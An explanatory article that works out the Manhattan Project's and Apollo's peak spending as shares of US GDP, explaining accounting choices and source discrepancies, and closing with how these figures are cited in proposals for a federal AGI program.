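# Manhattan Project and Apollo spending as peak shares of US GDP

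## How a program's peak share of GDP is calculated

The Manhattan Project, which ran from 1942 to 1946, was the United States' secret program to build an atomic bomb during World War II. It produced the two bombs the country dropped on Japan in August 1945. NASA's Apollo program ran from 1960 to 1973 and landed astronauts on the Moon six times. *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Stine 2009), a Congressional Research Service (CRS) report, puts their costs at $2.2 billion and $19.4 billion, respectively, in the dollars of the time. These sums are hard to interpret today because prices have risen a great deal and the economy has grown even faster. Writers therefore tend to quote a program's peak share, which is spending in its most expensive year as a percentage of gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything produced in a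 country in a year. The usual figure is about 0.4% for the Manhattan Project and either 0.4% or 0.8% for Apollo. Both programs' figures now serve as benchmarks in proposals for a government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive tasks.

### The formula and the choices behind it

The calculation is a single division:

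peak share = spending in the most expensive year ÷ GDP in that year

By Stine's figures, Apollo's funding peaked at $3.0 billion in 1966, when GDP was $752.9 billion according to the official tables of the time. Dividing funding by GDP gives 0.398%, which rounds to 0.4%. Disagreements come from the choice of spending and GDP figures.

The most important decision is which spending to count as part of the program. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, used NASA's budget submissions to Congress to calculate $20.6 billion in direct costs, meaning spacecraft, rockets and mission operations. New space centers, civil servants' salaries and the tracking network bring the total to $25.8 billion. Dreier then adds Project Gemini, whose crews practiced meeting another craft in orbit, and the robotic probes that mapped the lunar surface, for a total of $28 billion for the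 whole lunar effort. Each total is defensible, and the largest exceeds the smallest by more than a third. The 0.8% figure is broader still, covering all of NASA's spending. The Manhattan Project's cost also depends on what is counted. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* excludes Army Air Forces spending on modifying 46 B-29 bombers and training the unit that flew the atomic missions.

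The calculation also requires an accounting measure, because federal money is recorded at several stages and the amount differs at each. Congress first passes an appropriation, which sets how much an agency may commit. The agency then signs contracts, and each legally binding commitment is an obligation. The last stage is outlays, which the Congressional Budget Office defines as the checks and transfers that settle the obligations.

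An agency can commit money years before it pays it out. Suppose it signs $3 billion of contracts in one year and pays them off at $1 billion a year over three years. Its peak year is $3 billion in obligations but $1 billion in outlays, so the program's peak share of GDP is three times as large when measured by obligations. Real programs keep signing new contracts while they pay for old ones, which narrows the gap considerably. But a growing program's obligations still exceed its outlays, and the choice of measure can change both the size of the peak and the year it falls in.

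Budget figures also follow the fiscal year (FY), the government's accounting year. According to the *Historical Tables* of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the fiscal year ran from July to June until 1976 and was named for the year in which it ended, so FY1966 began in July 1965. GDP statistics usually cover calendar years. Dividing fiscal 1966 spending by calendar 1966 GDP therefore compares the spending with the economy six months later, which makes the share slightly too small if the economy is growing. OMB avoids this mismatch by calculating GDP for fiscal years.

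### The CRS table

Stine wrote for a Congress that was debating energy. A House bill of January 2009 had the title "New Manhattan Project for Energy Independence", and the report tested the analogy by setting the two famous programs beside federal research and development (R&D) on energy technology since the oil crisis of the 1970s. Its main results are these:

| Program | Total cost (2008 dollars) | Fiscal years | Average per year (2008 dollars) | Share of federal outlays, peak year | Share of GDP, peak year |
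|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1942–1946 | $22 billion | 5 | $4 billion | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Apollo, 1960–1973 | $98 billion | 14 | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.4% |
| Energy technology R&D, 1974–2008 | $118 billion | 35 | $3 billion | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The last two columns look odd side by side. Apollo took more than twice as large a slice of the federal budget as the Manhattan Project did, yet the two took the same slice of the economy. An identity explains it:

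share of GDP = share of outlays × (outlays ÷ GDP)

The identity holds for any program in any year, since the outlays cancel. It also means that dividing a program's share of GDP by its share of federal outlays gives federal outlays as a share of GDP. The table's figures imply that federal outlays were about 40% of GDP at the Manhattan Project's peak (0.4 divided by 1.0) and about 18% at Apollo's (0.4 divided by 2.2). In 1944, national defense took $79.1 billion of the $91.3 billion in outlays, according to the Office of Management and Budget. Two decades later the federal budget was a much smaller part of the economy, so a program with the same share of GDP took up a larger share of the budget.

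Those implied ratios can be checked against official budget data, including the edition of the Office of Management and Budget's tables that Stine used. The American Presidency Project's *Federal Budget Receipts and Outlays* gives the same ratios using later GDP estimates, which had been revised upward. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Federal Net Outlays as Percent of Gross Domestic Product* divides fiscal-year outlays by calendar-year GDP.

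| Outlays as a percentage of GDP | 1944 | 1945 | 1946 | 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Management and Budget, FY2009 edition | 43.6 | 41.9 | 24.8 | 17.9 |
| The American Presidency Project, revised GDP | 42.7 | 41.0 | 24.2 | 17.2 |
| Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, calendar-year GDP | 40.7 | 40.7 | 24.3 | 16.5 |

Apollo passes, since outlays were 17.9% of GDP in its peak year and 2.2% of that is 0.39%. Energy research also passes, since outlays in its peak year, 1980, were 21.7% of GDP and 0.5% of that is 0.11%. The Manhattan Project passes if its peak was in 1944 or 1945, but the source note under Stine's table lists the peak year as 1946, and the identity gives only 0.25% for that year. Rounding can't explain the difference, because a budget share that rounds to 1.0% and a GDP share that rounds to 0.4% require outlays between 33% and 47% of GDP, and outlays had fallen well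 below that by 1946. Brookings names 1944 as the year of highest spending, which fits. The note's "1946" is most likely a slip, and the percentages in the table still look sound.

The choice of GDP series makes little difference. Apollo's $3.0 billion is 0.40% of GDP in the old fiscal-year series, 0.38% in the revised one and 0.37% on calendar-year GDP, all of which round to 0.4%. A dispute over whether the share was 0.4% or 0.8% must therefore come from differences in the spending figure.

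Stine's Apollo spending figures derive from a NASA compilation. Its best-known version is a table on the agency's history website titled "Apollo Program Budget Appropriations", but Dreier found that the entries are obligations for most years and proposed spending for two, not appropriations. The table also omits some direct costs and all indirect costs. The 2.2% in the CRS table is therefore a ratio of obligations to outlays, which is not quite a share of outlays, and it leaves out those costs.

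The budget-share column is a better guide to a government's priorities than the GDP-share column because it measures how much of the government's spending went to one program. The GDP share measures how much of the country's resources the program used, regardless of who controlled them. The conversion between the two depends on federal spending as a share of GDP, which changes over time. Federal outlays were about 23% of GDP in 2024, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' series, so a program that took 0.4% of GDP that year would have needed about 1.7% of the federal budget, which is closer to Apollo's share than to the Manhattan Project's.

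### Inflation-adjusted and GDP-equivalent cost

Historical costs also reach modern readers as sums in today's dollars, and two quite different conversions go by that description. An inflation-adjusted cost restates the old sum in a later year's prices. A GDP-equivalent cost is the sum that would take up the same share of a later year's GDP as the original did of its own:

GDP-equivalent cost = original spending × (later GDP ÷ GDP in the year of spending)

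Dreier illustrates the difference with bread. A 50-cent loaf in 1961 took a larger share of an average household's income than a $3 loaf does now.

For Apollo, the two methods give very different results. Dreier's *Project Apollo 1960 - 1973*, a spreadsheet for The Planetary Society, a nonprofit that promotes space exploration, converts the original $28.0 billion into $326.0 billion by prices and $717.4 billion by share of GDP. However, the price figure is in 2024 dollars, while the GDP figure is the amount that would have matched the effort in 2020. The economy grew from $21.4 trillion to $29.3 trillion between those years, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' *Gross Domestic Product*, so scaling up the GDP figure gives roughly $980 billion for 2024. On a common base, the GDP-equivalent cost is about three times the inflation-adjusted cost, rather than the little over twice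 that the spreadsheet's columns suggest. The gap between the base years will widen if people keep quoting the $717 billion, because the price figure is still being updated. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* now puts it at $338 billion in 2025 dollars.

An inflation-adjusted figure also depends on the choice of price index. Dreier adjusts most of the spending year by year with NASA's New Start Index, which tracks the cost of aerospace projects, because he considers the Consumer Price Index suited to household goods and not to Moon programs. Stine used the price index for GDP as a whole. A GDP-equivalent cost requires only GDP in the two years, which is an advantage over long periods in which the things money buys have changed.

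The $326 billion figure approximates what NASA would pay to do the same work at 2024 prices. The $980 billion figure is what the country would have to spend for the effort to take up as large a share of GDP as Apollo did.

### Peak year and total cost

A peak share covers only one year, so it doesn't reflect how long the spending lasted. In Stine's table, Apollo and the Manhattan Project have the same peak share, 0.4% of GDP, but Apollo cost more than four times as much after inflation because it lasted nearly three times as long and GDP was far larger by the 1960s. Energy research cost $118 billion, more than either program, but Congress spread the money over 35 years and the peak share never rose above 0.1%.

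Programs with the same average spending can have very different peak shares. Energy research received about $7 billion a year in 2008 dollars between 1975 and 1980, the same as Apollo's average, but its peak share was only a quarter of Apollo's. This was partly because the economy had grown by 1980 and partly because Apollo's spending was bunched around its peak. Apollo spent $3.0 billion in 1966, more than twice its yearly average, when its rockets and spacecraft were still in development three years before the first landing. The Planetary Society describes this early peak as typical of space projects, whose costs fall once the work shifts from development to production and operations.

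Total cost measures what it takes to finish a program. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) uses it to compare the roughly $290 billion that Apollo had cost by its first landing with a projected $105 billion for Artemis, NASA's current return to the Moon (both in 2025 dollars). Peak share of GDP instead measures how much of its output a country was willing to devote to a program at the program's peak.

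Dividing a program's total cost by a single year's GDP overstates its peak share, because it compares several years of spending with one year of output. The Manhattan Project's $2.2 billion, spent over five years, comes to about 1% of GDP in fiscal 1944, more than twice its peak share. Apollo's $19.4 billion, spent over fourteen years, comes to about 2.6% of GDP in fiscal 1966, more than six times its peak share. The 1% for the Manhattan Project is especially easy to misread because it happens to match the 1.0% in Stine's table, which is a share of federal outlays.

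## The Manhattan Project: about 0.4% of GDP in 1944

The Manhattan Project's spending peaked in 1944 at $939 million. US GDP that year was about $224 billion, so the project's share was 0.42%.

The spending figure comes from a monthly table in *The New World*, a 1962 history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson that the U.S. Department of Energy calls the best reference work on the project. Stan Norris, who wrote a biography of the project's commander, General Leslie Groves, copied the table into a comment under *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013), an article by the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein. The annual totals are:

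| Calendar year | Spending (millions of dollars) |
|---|---|
| 1942 (from August) | 16.1 |
| 1943 | 344.6 |
| 1944 | 939.4 |
| 1945 | 610.3 |
| 1946 | 281.0 |
| Total | 2,191.5 |

### Total cost

Published totals range from under $1.9 billion to $2.2 billion, mainly because they cover spending up to different dates. By the end of August 1945, the month of the bombings, the project had spent $1.75 billion. The total reached $1.91 billion in December 1945 and $2.19 billion in December 1946, just before the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over. A separate site-by-site table in Hewlett and Anderson's book, which Brookings reproduces, comes to $1.89 billion through December 1945, about 1% less than the monthly figures. Gosling's *The Manhattan Project*, a short history for the Department of Energy, puts spending at $2.2 billion "by the end of the war", but the project spent a fifth of that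 after the bombings.

The monthly table includes research from before the Army took charge. Its first entry, $15 million for August 1942, covers what civilian agencies had already spent on nuclear fission, according to Wellerstein's encyclopedia article *Manhattan Project* (2019). The table omits the bombers, but they would add little. Modifying the 46 B-29s and training their unit cost $76 million in 1996 dollars, or less than $7 million at wartime prices by Brookings' own conversion rate. Buying the aircraft would add about $29 million, at the $640,000 apiece that Wellerstein mentions in the comments to *The price of the Manhattan Project* (2013). Even if all the bomber spending had fallen in 1944, the peak share would still round to 0.4%.

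Spending reached 0.4% of GDP because the work required far more money than anyone had planned. Stine cites an original estimate of $148 million for 1942 to 1944, but actual spending over those years was $1.3 billion, nearly nine times as much. In 1942 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed the government's wartime research, recommended an all-out effort costing $400 million, and President Franklin Roosevelt approved it. Spending passed that sum in January 1944, before the project had produced a bomb.

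### Calculating the peak share

The peak share can also be worked out from a daily rate. Wellerstein's encyclopedia article puts the Army's average spending in 1944 at $2.5 million a day, a figure from the fiscal volume of the *Manhattan District History*, a classified account that Groves commissioned late that year. Since 1944 was a leap year:

$2.5 million × 366 days = $915 million

$915 million ÷ $224 billion of GDP = 0.41%

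$915 million ÷ $91.3 billion of federal outlays = 1.00%

The GDP figure is for the calendar year and is inferred from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis' ratio of outlays to GDP. Using the monthly table's total of $939 million, the project's spending was 0.42% of GDP and 1.03% of outlays. The two estimates are consistent because $2.5 million is a rounded daily average; the monthly table gives $2.57 million a day.

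Annualizing a single busy month gives a higher share of GDP. Gosling writes that spending reached $100 million a month by mid-1944. A full year at that rate would have cost $1.2 billion, or 0.53% of GDP and 1.3% of outlays. But the project passed $100 million in only one month, August 1944, when it spent $111 million. Multiplying August by twelve gives 0.60% of GDP, but the project never came close to sustaining that rate, and it spent less than $75 million in both July and September.

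Using a different twelve-month period hardly changes the total. The most expensive one, from April 1944 to March 1945, cost $946 million, less than 1% more than calendar 1944.

### Why the peak year was not 1946

The monthly figures also rule out 1946, the peak year given in the source note to Stine's table. The fiscal-year rows below add up the monthly figures from July to June and use fiscal-year GDP from the edition of the Office of Management and Budget's tables that Stine used. The calendar-year rows use calendar-year GDP but outlays from the fiscal year with the same number.

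| Period | Project spending (millions of dollars) | Share of federal outlays | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar 1944 | 939 | 1.03% | 0.42% |
| Calendar 1945 | 610 | 0.66% | 0.27% |
| Calendar 1946 | 281 | 0.51% | 0.12% |
| Fiscal 1944 | 730 | 0.80% | 0.35% |
| Fiscal 1945 | 857 | 0.92% | 0.39% |
| Fiscal 1946 | 356 | 0.64% | 0.16% |

The note's date of 1946 is wrong. Federal outlays were $55.2 billion in fiscal 1946, so a program that took 1.0% of them would have spent about $550 million. GDP was about $223 billion, so a program that took 0.4% of it would have spent about $890 million. The Manhattan Project actually spent much less than either amount that year. Stine's source for the project was the appendix to *The New World* that contains the monthly table, which lists 1946 spending as among the lowest of any year.

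Both of Stine's percentages are consistent with spending in calendar 1944. Counting by fiscal year moves the peak to fiscal 1945, which began in July 1944, and lowers the budget share to 0.9%. Stine probably divided a calendar year's spending by a fiscal year's outlays. The mismatch is small, and the GDP share rounds to 0.4% either way.

### Where the money went

Most of the money was spent on factories. The site-by-site figures run through December 1945. The last column comes from Hewlett and Anderson's division of costs into "plant" and "operations", which Wellerstein tabulates.

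| Site or purpose | Cost (millions of dollars) | Share of total | Plant as a share of the site's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee (mainly uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% | 74% |
| Hanford, Washington (plutonium production) | 390 | 21% | 87% |
| Special materials, mostly uranium | 103 | 5% | 20% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico (bomb design) | 74 | 4% | 50% |
| Research and development | 70 | 4% | 91% |
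| Government overhead | 37 | 2% | 61% |
| Heavy water plants | 27 | 1% | 59% |
| Total | 1,890 | 100% | 73% |

Building and running two uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge took 52% of the money, while Los Alamos, the laboratory that dominates popular accounts, took 4%. A uranium bomb needs a high concentration of uranium-235, an isotope that makes up less than 1% of natural uranium. It is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it by its slightly lower mass. The K-25 plant ($512 million) forced uranium gas through a porous barrier that the lighter molecules crossed a little faster. The Y-12 plant ($478 million) used magnetic fields to separate streams of uranium ions.

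The project built both K-25 and Y-12 because nobody knew which would work at scale. It eventually ran them in sequence with a smaller plant, S-50. S-50 raised the uranium-235 content from 0.72% to 0.86%, K-25 raised it to 23%, and Y-12 raised it to an average of 84%. Hanford was a further hedge, since it made plutonium, a different bomb fuel. A good part of the 0.4% therefore went to pursuing several routes at once rather than waiting to see which was best.

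The project could still have failed when spending peaked. In the summer of 1944, Gosling writes, Y-12 was having operating problems, K-25 lacked a usable barrier and Hanford was short of uranium fuel. Los Alamos could not guarantee a working weapon even if the plants supplied their material.

Plant accounted for 73% of the total and operations for 27%. Hewlett and Anderson don't define the two terms. Wellerstein guesses that plant means construction and other one-off purchases, while operations means day-to-day costs such as labor and electricity. Plant must be a fairly loose category, since it includes 91% of the research line. Still, the split explains why spending fell after 1944, when construction was winding down and the plants cost less to run than to build. It also makes the average cost of a bomb a poor measure. Brookings divides $20 billion, the cost through August 1945 in 1996 dollars,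 by the four devices the project made and gets $5 billion each. Most of that money bought the capacity to go on making bombs after the war.

### Comparison with other war spending

The project was large for a single weapon, but several more ordinary kinds of equipment cost more. Brookings compares it with deliveries that the Army recorded in its *Statistical Review*, all in 1996 dollars:

| Item | Cost (billions of 1996 dollars) |
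|---|---|
| All tanks | 64 |
| All artillery | 37.6 |
| All bombs, mines and grenades | 31.5 |
| Small arms, without ammunition | 24 |
| Manhattan Project, through August 1945 | 20 |

Wellerstein calls the B-29 bomber the most expensive American project of the war and puts its development and production at about $3 billion in 1945 dollars, against $2 billion for the atomic bomb. Brookings estimates that the whole American war effort cost $3.3 trillion in 1996 dollars, of which the Manhattan Project was 0.6%. That is lower than the project's 1.0% share of federal outlays in 1944 because war spending was already high in 1942 and 1943, before most of the project's spending took place.

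### What a share of wartime GDP leaves out

In 1944 a program could have the money for steel and still be unable to get it. The War Production Board, which controlled American industry during the war, gave each program a priority rating, and manufacturers had to fill highly rated orders first. The Board also rationed steel, copper and aluminum by quarterly allotment. The Manhattan District's *Priorities Program* (1947), one volume of the Army's internal history, describes how the project obtained higher priority.

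The project's general priority rating in July 1942 was no better than that of other war construction, because officials did not want to draw attention to it. Two months later, it gained the authority to give individual orders an emergency AAA rating. The general rating rose in March 1943 and reached AA-1 in July 1944. By May 1944 the Under Secretary of War was writing that the project's priority was "above that of any other activity". The project also obtained hundreds of directives that overrode factories' production schedules. It tried to limit the disruption by using silver in place of copper and finding secondhand machine tools, but other programs still had to wait. The project's accounts include what it paid for materials but not the cost of those delays.

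The pressure was greatest in construction. In September 1943 James Byrnes, who headed the Office of War Mobilization and was skeptical of the project, cited an estimate that it was using more than half of all Army construction labor and steel. Wellerstein's wording leaves it unclear whether "Army" also applies to the steel, but it almost certainly does, because a project that spent $345 million in 1943 could not have used half of US steel output. Even on this narrower reading, the project's share of Army construction labor and steel was more than a hundred times its share of GDP.

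Oak Ridge used about 0.9% of the electricity generated in the country, according to generation records that the physicist Cameron Reed tracked down. Wellerstein cites these records in rejecting the widely repeated claim that the site used a seventh of the total. The 0.9% share, for a single site, was roughly twice the whole project's share of GDP.

The project employed 125,310 people at its peak in mid-1944, or about 0.2% of the American labor force. This understates the work involved because it excludes workers at raw material suppliers. Turnover was also high. An average of 17% of construction workers left each month at Oak Ridge, and 20% at Hanford. Allowing for replacements, Wellerstein estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb during the war, or 0.9% of the labor force. The 0.9% counts everyone who worked on the project over several years, so the 0.2% is the better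 comparison for a peak share of GDP.

A program that takes 1% of federal outlays would normally have to compete for the money in Congress, but Roosevelt approved the Manhattan Project without consulting any outside body, and its funds moved through secret channels. According to Stine, the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress who asked about the project from inquiring further or visiting its sites. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding for it. The project had already spent about $430 million by then, and most of the members who voted for the money did not know the project existed.

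## Apollo and NASA: why sources give both 0.4% and 0.8%

The 0.8% figure, which the research organization Epoch AI uses, is the peak share for all of NASA, not just Apollo. In fiscal 1966 NASA spent $5.9 billion on all its work, including weather satellites, planetary probes and aircraft research. That was about twice what Apollo received.

The exact amounts are in the *NASA Historical Data Book*, a statistical record of the agency's first decade that NASA (2023) hosts online. GDP in fiscal 1966 was $752.9 billion and federal outlays were $134.5 billion, so the divisions are:

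Apollo: $2,971 million ÷ GDP = 0.39%

Apollo: $2,971 million ÷ federal outlays = 2.2%

NASA: $5,933 million ÷ GDP = 0.79%

NASA: $5,933 million ÷ federal outlays = 4.4%

These percentages are easy to mislabel. Moon Hoax Debunked's *The true cost of Apollo* (2017), an article on a website that rebuts claims that NASA faked the landings, gives NASA's peak share of the federal budget as 2.2%, which is Apollo's share. CBS News' *Apollo 11* gives the correct figure for NASA, 4.4%, and adds that the agency received 6.6% of discretionary spending, the part of the budget that Congress sets each year.

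The 0.8% figure also depends more on the choice of GDP series than the 0.4% figure does. NASA's outlays were 0.76% of GDP in the revised fiscal-year series, which rounds to 0.8%, but 0.73% of calendar-year GDP, which rounds to 0.7%.

### NASA's total for 1966

Stine gives NASA's total funding in fiscal 1966 as $4.5 billion, well below the $5.9 billion in outlays. An appendix to *Chariots for Apollo*, NASA's history of the lunar spacecraft, gives the unrounded figure as $4,511.6 million. That is nearly the same as the $4,531 million Congress appropriated for NASA's research and development that year. The $4.5 billion leaves out NASA's other two appropriations, $584 million for salaries and running costs and $60 million for construction.

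The figure does not exactly match the research and development appropriation either. It is $19 million lower, and it also differs slightly from the account's obligations of $4,469 million. The most likely explanation is that it comes from a budget plan for the same account.

Dreier noticed that the "NASA Total" column in the version of this table on the agency's history website covers only research and development. In the *Chariots for Apollo* version, the column is limited to research and development only from fiscal 1964. Its entry for fiscal 1963, $3,674 million, matches NASA's total appropriations for that year. This switch makes NASA's funding appear to grow by 8% in fiscal 1964, when its appropriations grew by 39%.

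Depending on the measure, NASA's share of GDP in fiscal 1966 ranges from 0.6% to 0.8%:

| Measure, fiscal 1966 | Amount (millions of dollars) | Share of GDP | Share of federal outlays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo obligations | 2,971 | 0.39% | 2.2% |
| NASA total in *Chariots for Apollo* | 4,512 | 0.60% | 3.4% |
| NASA appropriations | 5,175 | 0.69% | 3.8% |
| NASA obligations | 5,351 | 0.71% | 4.0% |
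| NASA outlays | 5,933 | 0.79% | 4.4% |

NASA's outlays were higher than its obligations in 1966 because it was still paying for earlier contracts. By June 1965 the agency had committed about $2.8 billion more than it had paid out. Over the next year its payments exceeded its new commitments by $582 million, and construction accounted for just over half of the difference.

The usual comparison of 0.4% with 0.8% mixes two accounting measures, because the Apollo figure counts obligations and the NASA figure counts outlays. Measured by obligations, Apollo's share is 0.39% and NASA's is 0.71%. Apollo's outlays have no separate series. If they exceeded its obligations by 6%, as outlays did across the whole research and development account, Apollo's share would be 0.42%.

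### How the peak year depends on the measure

NASA's busiest year was fiscal 1965 or fiscal 1966, depending on the stage at which the money is counted. These are NASA's figures, in millions of dollars:

| Fiscal year | Apollo obligations | NASA appropriations | NASA obligations | NASA outlays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 447 | 1,825 | 1,692 | 1,257 |
| 1963 | 1,161 | 3,674 | 3,448 | 2,552 |
| 1964 | 2,225 | 5,100 | 4,865 | 4,171 |
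| 1965 | 2,709 | **5,250** | **5,501** | 5,093 |
| 1966 | **2,971** | 5,175 | 5,351 | **5,933** |
| 1967 | 2,878 | 4,968 | 5,012 | 5,426 |
| 1968 | 2,535 | 4,589 | 4,520 | 4,724 |

NASA's appropriations and obligations both peaked in fiscal 1965, a year before its outlays, but this makes little difference to its peak share of GDP. GDP in fiscal 1965 was about $687 billion, so that year's obligations were 0.80% of GDP, compared with 0.79% for outlays in fiscal 1966.

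Apollo's own obligations peaked in fiscal 1966, but its share of GDP was practically the same in fiscal 1965. Its share of the federal budget was larger in fiscal 1965, at 2.3%, because federal outlays were only $118.2 billion that year. Outlays grew by 14% in fiscal 1966, faster than Apollo's obligations.

### Competing totals for the program

Published totals for Apollo also vary according to what they include:

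| Total (dollars of the time) | Origin | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| $19.4 billion | Richard Orloff's *Apollo by the Numbers*, a NASA reference book | Spacecraft, rockets and operations, with large gaps before fiscal 1964 |
| $25.4 billion | NASA's written testimony to Congress, 1973 | The whole program, with no yearly figures |
| $25.8 billion | Dreier's reconstruction | $20.6 billion in direct costs and $5.2 billion for facilities, salaries and tracking |
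| $28.0 billion | Dreier's reconstruction | The same, plus $1.3 billion for Gemini and $0.9 billion for robotic lunar missions |
| $49.4 billion | The Planetary Society | All of NASA, 1960–1973 |

Stine used Orloff's total. Most of the gap between that total and Dreier's direct costs comes from the early years. For fiscal 1960 to 1963, *Chariots for Apollo*, which has the same yearly series as Orloff, lists $778 million for Apollo, whereas the *Historical Data Book* records obligations of $1,834 million. The *Data Book* has $555 million for the Saturn I rocket alone in those years, against $91 million in *Chariots for Apollo*. The series also includes some money that was never spent. Its figure of $160 million for fiscal 1962 includes $108 million for flight, biomedical and reentry tests that Dreier traced to a budget request and could not find in later spending records.

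None of this affects Stine's peak share of 0.4%. The $19.4 billion total is too low, but the two sources differ by only $4 million, or 0.1%, for fiscal 1966.

The $25.4 billion in the 1973 testimony is more complete, but a single total cannot give a peak share. Dreier (2020) points out in *A Higher-Fidelity Cost Analysis of Project Apollo* that such a total also can't be adjusted accurately for inflation, because prices rose at different rates over the program's life. He took his yearly figures from the budget requests for fiscal 1961 to 1974, each of which lists what NASA had actually committed two years earlier. His total came within 1.6% of the one in the testimony.

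Dreier included work on the Saturn rockets from before Apollo formally began, because NASA used the rockets mainly for the lunar program. This is why his total for launch vehicles is $9.4 billion, while NASA reported $9.1 billion.

### Whether overhead changes the 1966 share

Facilities and salaries are harder to assign to Apollo because NASA's centers worked on many programs at once. Dreier relied on two internal documents from the agency's budget office. An undated one, probably from 1969, covers fiscal 1961 to 1968, and a cost summary from February 1973 covers the remaining years. The $5.2 billion is therefore largely NASA's own estimate of Apollo's share of its spending on construction, salaries and the tracking network.

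Over the whole program, these indirect costs add 25% to the direct ones. If the same ratio held in fiscal 1966, Apollo cost $3.7 billion that year, or 0.49% of GDP. This estimate is probably a little high, because most of the construction was over. According to NASA's *Budget Estimates, Fiscal Year 1967, Volume III, Construction of Facilities*, planned construction for human spaceflight fell from $199.8 million in fiscal 1965 to $21.4 million in fiscal 1966.

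A rough check gives a similar answer. Dreier puts Apollo's peak at about $42 billion a year in 2025 dollars. His inflation adjustment multiplies the program's total cost by about 12, so the peak would be about $3.5 billion in the dollars of the time, or 0.47% of GDP. His broader accounting raises the peak share from 0.4% to about 0.5%.

Apollo's share of GDP reaches 0.8% only if it includes spending that had nothing to do with the Moon. In fiscal 1966, NASA obligated $1.15 billion for salaries, construction and tracking. Gemini and the robotic lunar missions took another $326 million, excluding the probes' launch rockets. Even with all of this added to Apollo's own spending, the total is $4.4 billion, or 0.6% of GDP.

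### The rise and fall of Apollo's spending

In May 1961 President John F. Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a lunar landing. His budget amendment added $549 million to the $1.2 billion NASA had already requested for the coming fiscal year. Apollo's obligations then rose nearly sixteenfold, from $190 million in fiscal 1961 to $2,971 million in fiscal 1966. By fiscal 1969, which ended about two weeks before Apollo 11 lifted off, the program's funding had fallen to $2,025 million, about a third below the peak.

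The yearly figures in NASA's spacecraft history show why the peak came three years before the landing. Engine development funding peaked in fiscal 1965, funding for the Saturn V rocket and the command and service modules in fiscal 1966, and lunar module funding in fiscal 1967. Mission support funding was still growing in fiscal 1968.

Employment rose and fell in a similar way. NASA and its contractors employed 46,700 people in June 1960 and 411,000 in June 1965, when more than nine-tenths worked for contractors. By June 1968, a year before the landing, the total had fallen to 246,200.

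Politics also contributed to the decline in NASA's budget. NASA's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*, a history of the lunar missions, links the tighter budgets to President Lyndon Johnson's Great Society social programs and the Vietnam War. For fiscal 1967, NASA asked for $5.58 billion and received $4.97 billion. But Apollo was barely affected, according to NASA's *Chariots for Apollo*, and the cuts fell on Apollo Applications, a planned follow-on program. The early fall in Apollo's own spending was therefore due more to the completion of development work than to budget cuts.

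### Artemis as a slower program

Artemis has had a much flatter budget than Apollo. Dreier estimates that it has received an average of about $6 billion a year since 2017, after inflation, compared with Apollo's peak of $42 billion. For most of that time, its funding stayed level regardless of the engineering problems it faced. He argues that Apollo's early surge in funding let NASA tackle its hardest design problems at the start. Apollo took eight years from Kennedy's request to the first landing, while Artemis will take about eleven if it lands in 2028 as projected.

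The $6 billion average is hard to reconcile with the $105 billion that Dreier expects Artemis to cost by its first landing. Eight years at $6 billion come to $48 billion, which would leave $57 billion for the last three years, or $19 billion a year. The two figures probably cover different sets of projects. The $105 billion averages $9.5 billion a year over eleven years. The two averages are 0.02% and 0.03% of the 2024 US GDP of $29.3 trillion, less than a tenth of Apollo's peak share.

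Some of the difference arises because, as Dreier notes, Apollo had no commercial space industry to buy from and had to build much of the infrastructure that Artemis now uses. Economic growth explains more of it. If Artemis spent the $290 billion Apollo had cost by its first landing evenly over eleven years, it would cost about $26 billion a year, still only 0.09% of 2024 GDP.

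## The shares as benchmarks for an AGI project and for AI spending

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), a bipartisan body that advises Congress on relations with China, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. This was the first of 32 recommendations in the Commission's annual report, the *2024 Report to Congress*. All 12 members voted for the report.

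The Commission proposed that Congress let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and fund those contracts. It also proposed that the Secretary of Defense give AI-related items a "DX" rating, the higher of two priority levels that move government orders to the front of a supplier's queue. The DX rating is the modern counterpart of the AAA rating that the Manhattan Project used.

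The recommendation contains no budget or share of GDP; the percentages came from other writers. In the Reuters story *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, Tong noted the lack of any specific investment strategy.

### The Commission's reasons and its critics

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios in February 2025 that it was critical for the United States to reach AGI first. He acknowledged risks along the way but preferred that the American government, not the Chinese government, have the capability. Another commissioner, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was already racing towards AGI.

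Critics answered that the report contained no evidence of such a race. It runs to nearly 800 pages but mentions AGI only a handful of times, always in passages recommending the program. China's 2017 national AI plan aims for world leadership by 2030, but its targets are for the size of the industry, about 1 trillion yuan, not for AGI. The critics compared the Commission's warning to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, a supposed Soviet lead that turned out not to exist.

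Kuiken said he had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it had pulled ahead. His case therefore does not depend on proof of a race. It is a reason to prepare for a Chinese lead, but it does not answer the critics' point. It also does not help determine how much to spend, since it could support a budget of almost any size.

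### The Genesis Mission

The nearest federal counterpart so far is the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, though AGI is not its stated goal. President Donald Trump launched it by executive order in November 2025. The Energy Department leads the work, which aims to double scientific productivity within a decade, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). *White House Orders AI for Science* quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, as calling it the "largest marshaling of federal scientific resources since the Apollo program". Scientific American reported that it had no defined budget at that point.

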